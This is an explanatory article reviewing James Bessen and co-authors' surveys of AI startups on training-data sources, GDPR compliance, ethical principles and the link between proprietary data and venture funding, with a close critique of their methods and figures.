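# James Bessen on data, privacy regulation and the growth of AI startups

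## The first survey of AI startups, 2018

James Bessen is an economist at Boston University who studies how new technology changes firms and work. Since 2018 he and several co-authors have surveyed startups that build products with artificial intelligence (AI), asking where they get their data and how privacy law affects them. The main law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has governed the use of personal data since 25 May 2018. Two later papers are based on the same survey: a 2020 working paper on startups that deleted data because of the GDPR, and a 2022 article linking the data a startup holds itself to the venture capital (money invested in young firms for a share of ownership) it later raised.

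Bessen came to economics from business. He founded the software company Bestinfo in 1983, ran it for a decade, and developed the first desktop publishing program that showed a page on screen as it would print, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). He now directs the Technology & Policy Research Initiative at Boston University's law school. His 2022 book *The New Goliaths* argues that large firms have used their own software systems to entrench their dominance, according to Boston University's *James Bessen* profile. His co-authors on the 2018 survey were Robert Seamans and Stephen Michael Impink, both then at New York University's Stern School of Business, and Lydia Reichensperger, who worked at the Boston initiative. The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation paid for the work. Bessen also lists a 2018 gift from Google.org, without naming a project, which may be relevant because the subject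 is whether companies like Google shut newcomers out.

### Training data and where startups get it

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning system learns. To build a program that spots fraudulent invoices, a developer feeds it thousands of invoices already known to be fraudulent or legitimate and adjusts it until its guesses match. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, a draft of the 2022 article, described how a young firm short of training data struggles to launch a first product, then to raise money and grow. They also noted that a product in use generates new data, which the firm can use for further training, so data may matter more to competition than the finished products alone would suggest.

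An AI system gains less and less from more examples of a kind it has already seen, but the variety and recency of its data can matter a good deal. Impink, Sako and Seamans (2024), in *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service*, noted that firms can use open datasets for a language model's initial, general training, but need to collect their own data to tune it.

In the survey's question on data, as printed in the 2021 draft, executives could tick every source that applied. One option was "your firm's proprietary data", meaning data that the firm holds and can stop others from using. Two options covered customer data, which comes from the businesses a startup sells to and often describes those businesses' own customers and users. Others covered outside data providers, synthetic data and public data, which includes government statistics, pages scraped from the web and standard test collections.

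The commercial difference is who else can get the same data. Anyone can download a public dataset and build a similar product from it, which isn't possible with records held by a single firm. Customer data falls somewhere between, since a retailer that gives its sales records to one startup can usually give them to a competitor as well. Bessen and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 draft that they did not know what arrangements the startups had with their customers, so they treated customer data as a mixture of proprietary and public data.

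### What the GDPR requires of a firm that trains on personal data

Much of this data is about people, which makes the GDPR relevant. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and almost anything a firm might do with that information, including storing it.

The firm first needs a legal basis. The regulation lists six, of which the most likely for a startup are the person's consent, a contract with that person, or the firm's "legitimate interests". The third is the most flexible and the least certain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, explained how it applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A firm must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the data to pursue it, have no less intrusive way of doing so, and show that the rights of the people concerned do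 not outweigh it. The opinion came six years after the survey, and even in 2024 the Irish regulator, which had asked for it, reported that national authorities had no common position on such questions.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a firm must collect personal data for a specific purpose and tell people what it is when obtaining their data, according to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*. It may not then use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Suppose a shop collected addresses to deliver parcels and a startup now wants them to train a model that predicts spending. Unless the shoppers consent or a specific law allows it, whether the startup may use them depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, the context of collection, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the shoppers, and whether safeguards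 such as encryption are in place.

Data minimisation restricts the firm to the data it needs for its purpose. This is hard to apply to machine learning, because a developer often cannot tell in advance which details will help. Storage limits bar the firm from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. People can also demand erasure, for instance when the firm no longer needs their data, or when they withdraw their consent and the firm has no other legal ground for processing it. A startup that retrains its model every month on years of old records must therefore be able to justify keeping them.

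A startup's obligations for customer data also depend on whether it is a "processor" or a "controller". A processor handles personal data purely on a customer's behalf. It must follow the customer's documented instructions and, when the service ends, delete or return the data as the customer chooses. A controller decides why and how to use the data. A startup that uses one customer's records to improve the product it sells to everyone else is pursuing its own purpose, which fits the definition of a controller, and it then needs its own legal basis.

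A company with no office in the European Union still falls under the GDPR if it handles the personal data of people there to offer them goods or services, even free ones, or to monitor their behaviour. It must usually appoint a representative inside the Union. When planning the survey, Bessen and Seamans (2018) treated reliance on European customers as the sign that a startup was subject to the law (*Proposal for Paper on Startups’ Use of Data for Artificial Intelligence*). This is a reasonable shortcut, but it is looser than the legal test. For example, a Boston startup that analyses machine vibrations for a German factory has a European customer but may hold no personal data.

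### The sample

Bessen and Seamans dated their proposal 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. They had opened the survey on 9 May. They ran it because nobody had yet systematically asked firms how they gathered data for AI, and because startups seemed most likely to lack enough data. They also planned to check whether startups with proprietary data had higher valuations, an idea that later developed into the 2022 article.

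That November, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018) reported 179 completed responses in *The Business of AI Startups*. The online survey ran until September and had 22 questions, which they had first tested on academics and about half a dozen firms. Their main source of firms was Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. They selected firms that had "artificial intelligence" in their description, had raised some money and were still in business in 2015. That gave 1,246 firms, of which 103 answered, a response rate of 8.3%. The other 76 responses came from alumni of the Creative Destruction Lab, a startup incubator based in Toronto; from a list of machine-learning companies compiled by the researchers Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel; and from a notice in an AI newsletter from the publisher O'Reilly Media.

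More than nine in ten firms did not answer the questionnaire, so those that did may be unusual. The authors compared Crunchbase firms that responded with those that did not on staff numbers, founding year, funding rounds, investors and money raised, and found no difference significant at the 5% level. This is only mildly reassuring, because the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups are alike. Respondents had raised $4.2 million on average and non-respondents $10.5 million, which the authors described as "slightly less capital". A few enormous fundraisings could produce a gap like that by chance, which would explain why it was not significant. The comparison also leaves out the 76 firms from other sources.

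Over half of the respondents were in the United States or Canada, and none of the 26 Chinese firms contacted through Crunchbase replied. Most respondents had 50 employees or fewer, and two thirds were already shipping a product.

### Other people's data

The firms mostly trained on data that belonged to others. Customer data was the most common source, used by 80% of firms, while 63% used third-party data, including public data, and 51% used their own proprietary data. Most firms combined sources, and only 6% relied on their own data alone.

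Text was the most common type of data (used by 57% of firms), followed by transaction records (44%) and images (38%). Most firms kept needing new data. Roughly a quarter refreshed their models daily, another quarter weekly and another quarter monthly, while 13% did not refresh theirs with new data. A startup that refreshes its models monthly depends on continuing permission to use a customer's data, so the terms of the contract matter as much as the first delivery of data.

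Of the startups using customer data, 52% kept the right to reuse it for other purposes. Impink and colleagues later explained that startups able to carry data from one job to the next can work with other providers and enter new markets. In the 2024 round of the survey, they asked specifically about the right to pool data from different customers to improve the product. A startup without reuse rights may serve each client well but still have to start almost from scratch with the next one. A startup is also most likely to become a controller under the GDPR, the role with the heaviest legal duties, when it reuses data.

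Contracts were the most common safeguard, and 83% of firms used them to specify what each side could do with proprietary data. The appendix to the 2018 paper counts 78 firms with such contracts, which implies that only about 94 of the 179 answered that question. The next most common safeguards were encryption (55 firms) and password protection (52), and 46 firms removed details that could identify people.

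### Early answers on the GDPR

Bessen and colleagues found that only 22% of startups said the new law had affected their sales and marketing to countries outside the EU. The figure was 27% among firms headquartered in Europe, excluding the United Kingdom, but in a sample of this size the difference could be due to chance. The question did not cover sales within the EU or anything firms did to their data.

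Timing weakens these answers further. Bessen and Seamans mentioned in their proposal that about 100 responses had already come in by 25 May. If most of those were complete, more than half of the final sample had answered before the GDPR had been in force for a day. Firms had known about the rules since 2016 and could have prepared, so the answers still have some value, but they largely reflect expectations and preparation. In an early look at the startups that built their own technology, Bessen and Seamans found that, for every type of technology, fewer than half reported sales difficulties because of the GDPR. They suggested that the effect was only just being felt.

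Startups with customers in the EU used every type of data protection in the survey more than those without EU customers. Bessen and his coauthors did not attribute this difference to the GDPR. European customers may care more about privacy and insist on encryption whatever the law requires. The survey also recorded each firm's practices only once, so it could not show whether firms selling to Europe had tightened them in 2018 or had always been stricter. The two groups may have differed in other ways too. The smallest startups, for example, were slightly less likely to use contracts and encryption, so if they were also less likely to sell in Europe, size would account for part of the gap. Bessen and his coauthors concluded that it was too early to assess the GDPR's effect on AI startups. Their 2020 paper returned to the question by asking firms directly what they had changed.

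### Was data a barrier to entry?

Competition scholars were already arguing over whether data keeps newcomers out. Stucke and Grunes held that it does in online markets, where more users bring more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. Google's store of past searches is the standard example. Others, including Lambrecht and Tucker, doubted that data by itself could have this effect. Bajari and colleagues had found that, beyond a certain point, tracking more products did little to improve Amazon's predictions.

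Bessen and colleagues leaned toward the doubters. They accepted that data might block entry in a market like search, which needs huge and varied amounts of it, but judged that it clearly did not in many other markets. Their main evidence was that 80% of startups could train on customers' data and 63% on data from third parties, so a firm does not need a large dataset of its own to get started.

This shows that startups had a way to enter the market, but not how many could use it, because the sample includes only firms that had already done so. Every startup from Crunchbase had raised money and stayed in business. Founders who gave up because no customer would share its records never received the questionnaire.

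The authors also tried an indirect test that partly avoids this problem. They reasoned that if startups faced no barriers, their funding would be spread across industries in much the same way as all AI investment. They compared the funding of startups in their sample, sorted by the industries they sold to, with figures from a McKinsey survey of large and small firms. The shares roughly matched in many industries. But consumer packaged goods, transportation and logistics, and high tech and telecommunications had much larger shares of total investment than of startup investment, which the authors read as a sign of possible barriers there. The measure is rough because the McKinsey figures record how far firms had adopted AI, which the authors used as a proxy for spending. It also doesn't isolate the effect of data. The authors suggested that the gaps reflected the cost of developing self-driving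 cars, network effects in online commerce and advertising, and large firms' ownership of intellectual property.

They also examined privacy law as a possible barrier, and found little difference between small and large startups in the protections they used. This is weak evidence that the burden was equal, because a ten-person firm and a hundred-person firm may use the same contracts and encryption, but the legal bill takes up a much larger share of the smaller firm's budget.

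In a summary for a wider audience in *The Business of Artificial Intelligence Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018) wrote that most of the startups "do not rely on their own data". Since 51% used some of their own data, this is true only if "rely on" means relying on it entirely or mainly. The distinction matters because borrowed data may be enough to launch a product, while growth still depends on a firm having its own. When the group later matched survey answers to funding records, they found that the startups with proprietary data had gone on to raise more.

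## What startups did in response to GDPR, 2020 to 2021

By the spring of 2020, the GDPR had been in force for almost two years. In *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020) found that startups with customers in Europe were significantly more likely than others to have created a position to handle GDPR matters or to have moved resources to them.

We would expect this pattern if the law caused the changes, but it was almost certain to appear because a startup that sells only in Ohio has little reason to create a job for GDPR compliance. The comparison confirms that the most exposed firms reacted most, but it does not measure what the reaction cost them or whether they would have grown faster without the law.

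Startups without European customers are also an imperfect comparison group. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, listed the difficulty of finding a suitable control group among the main problems in studying the GDPR, along with uneven compliance and enforcement. Startups without European customers may follow the law anyway, because they hope to sell in Europe later or because a larger partner insists on it, and the comparison would then understate the law's reach. But differences in company size could explain part of the gap, as with the data protections in the 2018 survey.

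Bessen and colleagues also found that training data and frequent model refreshes were particularly important to startups using neural networks, which learn by adjusting a very large number of internal weights, and ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models. A law that makes firms delete training data would presumably hurt these startups most, though that is an inference from two separate results.

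### How many firms deleted data

About 70% of the startups had created a role to manage GDPR compliance, 63% had diverted resources to it and about three quarters had deleted data, according to Reason Foundation's *GDPR and constraints for AI startups*. Reason, an American think tank that favours free markets, took these shares from the 2020 paper but did not say how many firms they were based on or whether they covered every respondent. The Regulatory Review's *GDPR and Artificial Intelligence*, a research roundup from May 2020, also reports that a majority of respondents had deleted data.

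Reason's commentary also describes the surveyed firms as startups in Europe, although some were outside it. It presents explicit consent as a requirement for handling personal data, but consent is only one of six legal bases.

The deletion figure can be checked against the next round of the survey, in early 2021. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a working paper for the Brookings Institution, lists the three GDPR questions from that round: whether the firm had created a new position for GDPR compliance, reallocated resources to it, or deleted some data to comply. Only 63% of firms had done at least one of these things.

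In 2021, 63% of firms had taken at least one of the three steps, so at most 63% could have deleted data and at most 63% could have created new positions. The earlier paper reported higher shares, about three quarters for deleting data and 70% for new positions. Firms' answers cannot have changed from "yes" to "no" in the meantime, because the questions ask whether they have ever taken the step. The two sets of figures must therefore describe different groups of firms.

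The difference may come partly from which firms are counted. Firms could answer "I don't know or N/A", and excluding those that did raises the percentage of "yes" answers. But in 2021 about 101 of 160 firms had taken at least one step, so even if all 101 had deleted data, about 25 of the others would have to be excluded for the share to reach three quarters.

The 2021 firms may also have been newer. Bessen and colleagues classed 64% of them as less than three years old, which means they started in 2018 or later. A company founded after the GDPR took effect has no older data to bring into compliance. Until the denominators are clear, the three-quarters figure can safely be applied only to some group of respondents in the earlier round, not to AI startups in general.

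### What a "yes" leaves out

The 2021 question was "Have you deleted some data in order to comply with GDPR?" Even a precise percentage of yes answers would reveal little about how much the deletions harmed startups. A startup that deleted half of its labelled medical images would answer yes, but so would one that deleted 2,000 outdated addresses from a mailing list and lost no training data.

The value of the deleted data matters as much as the amount, since losing a few hundred rare examples may harm a model more than losing thousands of ordinary ones. The answers don't show which kind of data a firm deleted, whether it later replaced that data, or whether it kept an anonymised version that worked nearly as well.

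Startups would have deleted some of the data without the GDPR. Firms delete records when a customer's contract ends, when the records are too old to be useful, or when storage becomes a nuisance. A legal deadline can prompt a clear-out that was already overdue, and an executive looking back may attribute all of it to the GDPR. Deletion is also partly what the law was meant to achieve. If a startup had no legal ground to keep personal data, deleting it benefits the people in the records, so the deletion figure combines the law's burden on startups with its intended effect.

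The staffing answers are also limited, because the survey didn't record how many hours or how much money firms spent. More than 65% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and Bessen and colleagues argued in 2020 that hiring and moving staff could harm such firms in the longer run. That is plausible for a ten-person company that has to recruit a full-time compliance officer. But a "new position" could also be a title given to the operations manager, and "reallocated resources" could mean anything from a week of a programmer's time to a permanent legal budget.

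The group seems to have considered the question of cost unsettled. *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025), a document on its website, cites the 2020 paper but still asks whether policies such as the GDPR impose undue costs on AI startups.

### The supposed exemption for small firms

Reason also quoted the paper's remark that "some smaller firms with less than $1M in revenue are exempt from GDPR". This appears to be a mistake. Secure Privacy's *GDPR Exemptions for Startups* explains that the GDPR has no revenue threshold and no general exemption based on the number of employees. The regulation covers even a founder working alone with three test users in the EU.

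The regulation gives smaller organisations a limited exemption from paperwork. Article 30(5) frees those with fewer than 250 employees from keeping formal records of how they process personal data, according to Recording Law's *GDPR for Small Businesses*, unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk. The exemption also doesn't apply if the processing is more than occasional, so a startup that feeds customer records into its model every week would have trouble qualifying. Even if it did qualify, it would still have to meet every other requirement. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, so even a startup earning under a million could be fined up to €20 million.

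California's privacy law has a revenue test, but its threshold is much higher. According to ITIF's *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019), the law covered businesses that had at least $25 million in annual revenue, held data on more than 50,000 consumers, or earned half their revenue from personal data. Researchers were still recommending exemptions for smaller businesses under the GDPR when Walsh described a newer study of the regulation's costs in *GDPR reduced firms’ data and computation use*.

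The error matters for interpreting the results for small firms, which were more likely to report that the GDPR had affected them. In Reason's account, the law did not yet bind small startups, but they complied because it had become the standard and their investors expected them to outgrow the exemption soon. A simpler reason is that a startup that handled Europeans' data in order to sell to them was already bound by the law, even if it had little revenue, though investors may well have pressed startups to comply too.

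### Changes to products

Staff positions, resources and deleted data are all inputs. The findings in the 2020 abstract by Bessen and colleagues don't include any changes to products, such as removed features or delayed launches. The Regulatory Review mentioned that deleting data could slow startups' ability to innovate, but this is a prediction.

Nicholas Martin, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Karlsruhe, and three co-authors interviewed startups in Germany eight months after the GDPR took effect. In 2019 they described six ways firms had responded, three that stimulated innovation and three that constrained it.

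One stimulating response was "compliance innovation", in which a firm develops a new way of doing something to meet the rules. Another was "regulation-exploiting innovation", in which the rules create the market, as with software that tracks customers' consent. On the constraining side, Martin and his co-authors traced the most important obstacles to two provisions of the law. A later review by Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, describes one way such an obstacle can work, in which a firm gives up a new project because the risk assessments, documents and legal agreements become too demanding.

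Interviews of this kind can show that some startups responded in a particular way, but not how common that response was, so they do not show whether GDPR's stimulus or its constraint was larger. They do reveal a gap in the Bessen group's questionnaire. All three of its GDPR questions are about burdens, so startups had no way to report that they had built a better product because of the law or found customers who needed help complying with it.

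Larger German business surveys suggest that the net effect on products was small in the early years. Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed analyses of data from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, that found no fall in total innovation output up to 2020, but a change in its mix. Sales from products that were new to the firm but already on the market rose by 1.8%, while sales from wholly new products fell by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms were among those driving the shift. The analysts took this as a sign that reorganising data had helped firms improve existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein were more sceptical and suggested that many of the improvements may have been changes made only to comply, for which customers would not pay extra.

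They also knew of no empirical research that systematically linked the burden of GDPR compliance to innovation. The Bessen group's argument lacks this evidence too. The 2020 survey results do not show that startups that spend money on compliance have less to spend on their products, although it is reasonable to think so.

### Ethical principles and dropped data

The 2021 survey round was mostly about ethical AI principles, meaning a firm's own rules on matters such as bias, fairness and which data it will use. Between January and March 2021, the group contacted 3,790 startups and received 225 responses. The 6% response rate was lower than in 2018. The published percentages are based on 160 of the firms that responded.

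Bessen and colleagues found that 58% of the 160 firms had such principles. Because of them, 21% of all the firms had stopped using certain training data, 23% had turned down business and 7% had dismissed an employee. Only firms with principles could report these steps. Among those 93 firms, 33 (35%) had dropped training data and 37 (40%) had turned down business. These shares are substantial for young companies that need both data and sales to survive.

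*Ethics and AI Startups*, an earlier web summary by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, gives quite different figures: 30% of firms with principles had dismissed an employee and only 9% had turned down business. It probably swaps the two labels, since the table in the Brookings paper shows dismissals as by far the rarest of the three steps.

Bessen and colleagues examined whether experience with the GDPR might explain which firms dropped training data. They counted a firm as having GDPR experience if it answered yes to any of the three questions about positions, resources and deletion. They estimated that these firms were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to have dropped data, holding size and location in a major venture capital city constant. Since 21% of all firms had dropped data, this works out to roughly 28% of firms with GDPR experience and 9% of the rest. The estimate is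 imprecise because the sample had only 160 firms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 30 points.

They interpreted this as a sign that regulatory experience helps startups handle hard ethical choices. A firm that has already mapped its data and worked out what it may legally keep should find it easier to apply a rule of its own. But the measure is flawed because a startup can qualify as having GDPR experience by deleting data to comply, and the outcome this experience is supposed to explain is dropping training data.

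A single decision can count as both the cause and the effect in the survey. For example, a startup might have trained a face-recognition model on photographs collected from the web, then deleted them all in 2019 because it decided that it had no good legal basis for keeping them and that using them would violate its new ethical principles. It would answer yes both to deleting data for the GDPR and to dropping training data on ethical grounds.

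The circularity is only partial. Some firms qualified solely through a new position or reallocated resources, and some will have deleted one set of data for the GDPR and dropped another for ethical reasons. A simple test would be to rerun the regression with GDPR experience defined only by positions and resources. The tables in the Brookings paper use only the combined measure, so readers can't tell how much of the 18 points would remain.

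The pattern across outcomes gives some reason for suspicion. Firms with GDPR experience were not significantly more likely to turn down business or dismiss an employee, which are costly steps that do not overlap with the definition. Startups that collaborated with technology firms to get data were more likely to take both of these steps and to drop training data. The abstract of the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), links experience with privacy regulation to costly steps "like dropping training data or turning down business". In the Brookings regressions, GDPR experience is linked to dropping training data but not significantly to turning down business.

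Part of the 18-point gap also arises because firms without ethical principles were counted as not having dropped data because of them. Firms with GDPR experience were 24 points more likely to have principles, and 35% of firms with principles dropped data. Even if GDPR experience made no difference among firms with principles, the 24-point gap would therefore produce a gap of about 8 points in dropped data. This could be a real effect if dealing with the GDPR leads firms to write principles, but that is different from leading firms to act on the principles they have.

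Bessen and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer with Heckman's selection correction. This method estimates each firm's chance of answering the survey, here from traits such as age and location, then adds a term based on that estimate to the main regression. It cannot correct for traits that nobody observed. For instance, executives who cared about AI ethics may have been more willing to finish a survey about it, which would push up the 58%.

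They also matched firms on age, size and whether they were based in the United States. However, they matched firms with principles to firms without them, which does little to make firms with GDPR experience comparable to firms without it. The most obvious difference between firms with and without GDPR experience is the kind of data they handle. A startup working with patient records is more likely to need a compliance position than one that predicts crop yields from soil and rainfall, and more likely to find that some of its data raises ethical problems. The regressions did not control for customers' industry or the use of personal data.

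Bessen and his coauthors made no causal claim. They noted that all the data came from a single point in time, and accepted that firms might have taken the same steps without any principles or might have wrongly credited the principles for them.

In the 2021 survey, 45 of the 58 firms that had no ethical principles used neural networks, which fits the earlier finding about neural networks. Firms without principles were also more likely to call data the most important resource in their market. Bessen and colleagues suggested that such firms may be more concerned with getting data than with ethics. A startup whose product depends on a large dataset has the most to lose from a rule that might require it to give up some of that data.

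## Proprietary data and venture funding, the 2022 paper

In *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, published in *Research Policy* in 2022, Bessen and colleagues used fundraising to gauge what data is worth to a startup. They found that startups with proprietary data went on to raise more venture capital than startups without it. They discuss the GDPR only in their conclusion, and none of their calculations uses the survey's answers about it. The freely available text is a manuscript from June 2021, when the journal had asked for revisions, so some figures may have changed before publication.

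### Why investors might pay for exclusive data

Bessen and colleagues argue that rivals can easily copy a product built on public data. If two startups train invoice-checking software on the same public dataset, customers can make them compete on price, and neither can charge much. A startup that trained on invoices only it holds can charge more, and investors who expect those profits should be willing to put in more money. This reasoning comes from a school of business strategy that traces a firm's lasting advantage to resources that competitors can neither imitate nor replace.

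Proprietary data could be valuable for reasons other than exclusivity. Bessen and Seamans planned a similar comparison in 2018 to learn whether there are returns to scale in data. They reasoned that if there are none, startups with proprietary data should be worth about as much as startups using third-party data. A firm's own data may also suit its product better, whether or not a rival could collect something similar. Firms with proprietary data would raise more under any of these explanations, so a difference in funding does not by itself show that exclusivity is the cause.

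### From 2,517 firms to 150

Bessen and colleagues contacted 2,517 AI startups and received 325 responses over 15 months, a response rate of 13%. Of these, 271 firms answered the question about their data sources, and 159 of those had funding records in Crunchbase. Matching later removed nine. The main result is therefore based on 150 firms, or 6% of those contacted.

As in its ethics study, the group used Heckman's selection correction to account for firms that did not answer. In this paper, it estimated each firm's chance of answering from whether the firm had fewer than 11 employees and whether it was based in California or New York.

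The correction is most reliable when it includes a trait that affects whether a firm answers but not how much money it raises, and company size and location probably affect both. The manuscript is also inconsistent about location. Its text describes New York firms as over-represented and Californian firms as under-represented, but its summary statistics show the reverse, with California accounting for 33% of respondents and 24% of the firms contacted. The main estimate is 2.66 with or without the correction, but this is not very reassuring, because a correction based on three crude traits could easily miss whatever made some executives answer.

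Matching addresses the separate problem that startups with proprietary data may differ from those without it. Coarsened exact matching groups firms by broad categories, here age, number of employees and headquarters location (United States or EU). It then discards any group that contains only firms with proprietary data or only firms without it. Only nine firms dropped out, so the two kinds of startup already overlapped on these traits. They may still have differed in industry, product quality or founders' experience.

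The group then estimated this equation:

$$\log(\text{funding}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{data} + \text{controls} + \lambda + \text{error}$$

Funding is the amount a startup raised between 1 January 2019 and 31 May 2020. *Data* equals 1 if the startup used proprietary data and 0 otherwise, and λ is the term from the selection correction. The controls are the firm's age, the money it had raised before 2019 and whether it was based around San Francisco, where venture capital is concentrated. The regression also includes age squared, because investors may lose interest in a startup that has been around for years without growing much. The coefficient β₁ is the difference in log funding between startups with and without proprietary data that are similar on these measures.

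### The estimates

The manuscript's text labels the uncertainty around each estimate "SD", but the figures are standard errors, as the notes to its tables make clear.

| Startups with proprietary data | Firms in regression | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 2.66 | 1.02 |
| Without customer data | 150 | 4.82 | 1.68 |
| With customer data | 150 | 1.91 | 1.10 |
| In markets where owning data is a major advantage | 61 | 4.53 | 1.93 |
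| In other markets | 59 | −0.34 | 1.46 |

The main estimate stays between 2.2 and 2.7 whichever controls Bessen and colleagues include. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.7, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain. Proprietary data on its own explains about 3% of the variation in funding.

Startups that combined their own data with customer data had a smaller advantage, significant only at the 10% level. Bessen and colleagues concluded that the source of the data may matter, but they reported no test of whether this estimate differs from the one for startups without customer data. That group made up only 15% of respondents, or about 22 of the 150 firms. They call it "only proprietary data", which is misleading because the measure rules out customer data but not public data or data bought from other providers.

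The comparison group is a bigger problem. The hypothesis was that startups using only proprietary data would raise more money than startups relying on public data. But of the 44% of respondents with no proprietary data of their own, most (38% of all respondents) used customer data. The regressions therefore mainly compare startups that hold their own data with startups that use their customers' data. Only about 6% of respondents used neither, which is far too few to show how startups that depend on public data fare.

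Later summaries overstate these results. Goos and Savona (2024) wrote in *The governance of artificial intelligence*, their introduction to the journal's special issue, that US startups attract venture capital "only when they can count on proprietary data". But only 38% of the respondents were American, and an average difference in funding does not mean that startups without proprietary data raised nothing. Impink and colleagues later cited the 2022 paper as linking customers' proprietary data to funding, but in the manuscript's raw correlations, startups that used customer data raised less than others.

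Of the 150 firms, 120 also said how strong an advantage data ownership gave in their market. Proprietary data was associated with more funding only where executives called the advantage major. This is the result that best fits the theory, since exclusive data should matter most in such markets. Jang and Jang (2026), in *How Does AI Data Shape the Competitive Advantage of Artificial Intelligence Startups?*, similarly concluded that the strategic effect of a startup's data depends on how specific its audience is.

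But the difference between the two kinds of market is only just significant at the 5% level. In markets where data was not a major advantage, the confidence interval runs from about −3.2 to 2.5, so the effect there could be almost as large as the overall average. Executives whose datasets had impressed investors may also have been more likely to call data ownership a major advantage, which could create the pattern even if the markets were no different.

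### What an estimate of 2.66 means

Many startups raised nothing during those 17 months. Zero has no logarithm, so these firms have a value of 0 in the data, the same as if they had raised one dollar. The coefficient of 2.66 therefore does not mean that proprietary data multiplies a startup's funding by 14. In an ordinary regression on logs, it would mean that the outcome is about 14 times as large (e^2.66 ≈ 14).

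As a simplified example, suppose every startup that raised money raised $3.3 million, which has a natural log of about 15, and startups that raised nothing count as 0. The average log among respondents was 4.33, so about 29% of them must have raised money. A gap of 2.66 between startups with and without proprietary data would then equal a gap of 2.66/15, or about 18 percentage points, in the chance of raising any money.

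Since 56% of respondents had proprietary data, about 37% of those firms would have raised money, compared with 19% of the others. Having about twice the chance of raising money is a large difference, but far less than raising 14 times the money. In a sample of 150, it amounts to only about 15 additional firms raising funds.

The 14-fold figure also depends on the unit of currency. If the group had counted funding in thousands of dollars, the typical raise would have been 3,300, with a log of about 8.1. The same 18-point gap would have produced a coefficient of about 1.4, and the naive multiple would have shrunk to about four. With funding in cents, the multiple would have grown to 32. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that when the factor under study changes the chance that the outcome is zero, a researcher can get an effect of any size by choosing the units. They reran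 the analyses of ten articles in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation, and multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100% in five of them.

The result's statistical significance is more reliable than its size. Chen and Roth showed that as the units get smaller, the significance test becomes a test of whether the outcome is above zero. The 2.66 is therefore reasonable evidence that startups with proprietary data were more likely to raise money, but poor evidence of how much they raised. The group could have separated these two questions by reporting what share of each kind of startup raised anything, then comparing the amounts among those that did.

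Bessen and colleagues also ran a version that mostly avoids the problem, because a growth rate is the same in dollars and cents. They recorded whether each startup's funding had grown faster from 2019 onwards than before, and found that this was 25 percentage points more likely for firms with proprietary data, with a standard error of about 6 points. (Their text gives 23 points, which matches the regressions with fewer controls.) This estimate is much more precise than the main one, but it is not independent confirmation. The yes/no measure has a correlation of 0.87 with the log of later funding, probably because both depend mostly on whether a firm raised money after 2018.

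### Whether the data came before the money

Bessen and colleagues could not rule out that well-funded firms find it easier to get proprietary data. A startup with money can pay people to label images or install sensors in a customer's factory. But their appendix shows practically no correlation (0.006) between having proprietary data and the amount a startup had raised before 2019, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

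A possible overlap between the survey and the funding period is harder to dismiss. The group said the funding period came after the survey had ended, but the survey opened on 9 May 2018 and responses came in over 15 months. If those months ran without a break, the survey closed in August 2019, seven months into the funding period. A startup could have raised $5 million in February 2019, spent some of it on collecting data, and reported proprietary data in June. The first round, which ended in September 2018, brought in 179 responses, so as many as 146 of the 325 may have come later. Rerunning the regression with only the 2018 responses would remove the overlap.

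Funding during the 17-month period also reflects both a startup's success and the timing of its funding rounds. A startup that closed a large round in late 2018 may not have needed more money until the summer of 2020. It would count as zero, just like a startup that no investor wanted. Firms that had raised more before 2019 raised somewhat less during the period, which fits this explanation.

The most serious doubt concerns traits the group could not observe. Bessen and colleagues mentioned founders' connections and leadership, the reputation of earlier investors, accelerator programmes, partnerships with large cloud providers, and entrepreneurs who bring data from a previous company. A well-connected founder might persuade a hospital to share its scans and an investor to invest, without the scans influencing the investor. Partnerships deserve particular attention because Impink (2026) concluded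 in *The Role of Complementary Technical Asset in Scaling* that resources controlled by established firms shape how AI startups grow and how their investors cash out.

A working product could also explain both the data and the funding. Once customers start using a product, it generates records that the startup may regard as its own, and those customers also make the company more attractive to investors. Zhu and Motohashi (2024), in *The Fundraising of AI Startups*, used archived websites and web traffic to study AI startups' prototypes, and found that a prototype helped attract potential customers. The first survey had asked startups whether they were already shipping a product, but the funding regressions do not control for this.

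### The case against data-sharing rules

In a policy discussion that mentions the GDPR, Bessen and colleagues argued that privacy rules often make data more costly to collect and use, particularly for smaller firms, citing their own 2020 paper. They added that deleting data makes the remaining training data scarcer and more valuable. By that reasoning, a startup that can lawfully keep its data might gain from a strict law, because its competitors would find it harder to build a similar dataset. The paper's regressions don't test these claims, since they include no measure of deletions or compliance costs.

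Bessen and colleagues were sceptical that policies making firms share data would bring more AI startups into the market, because data that everyone can get does not set a product apart. Startups may hesitate to build on such data, and investors may hesitate to fund those that do.

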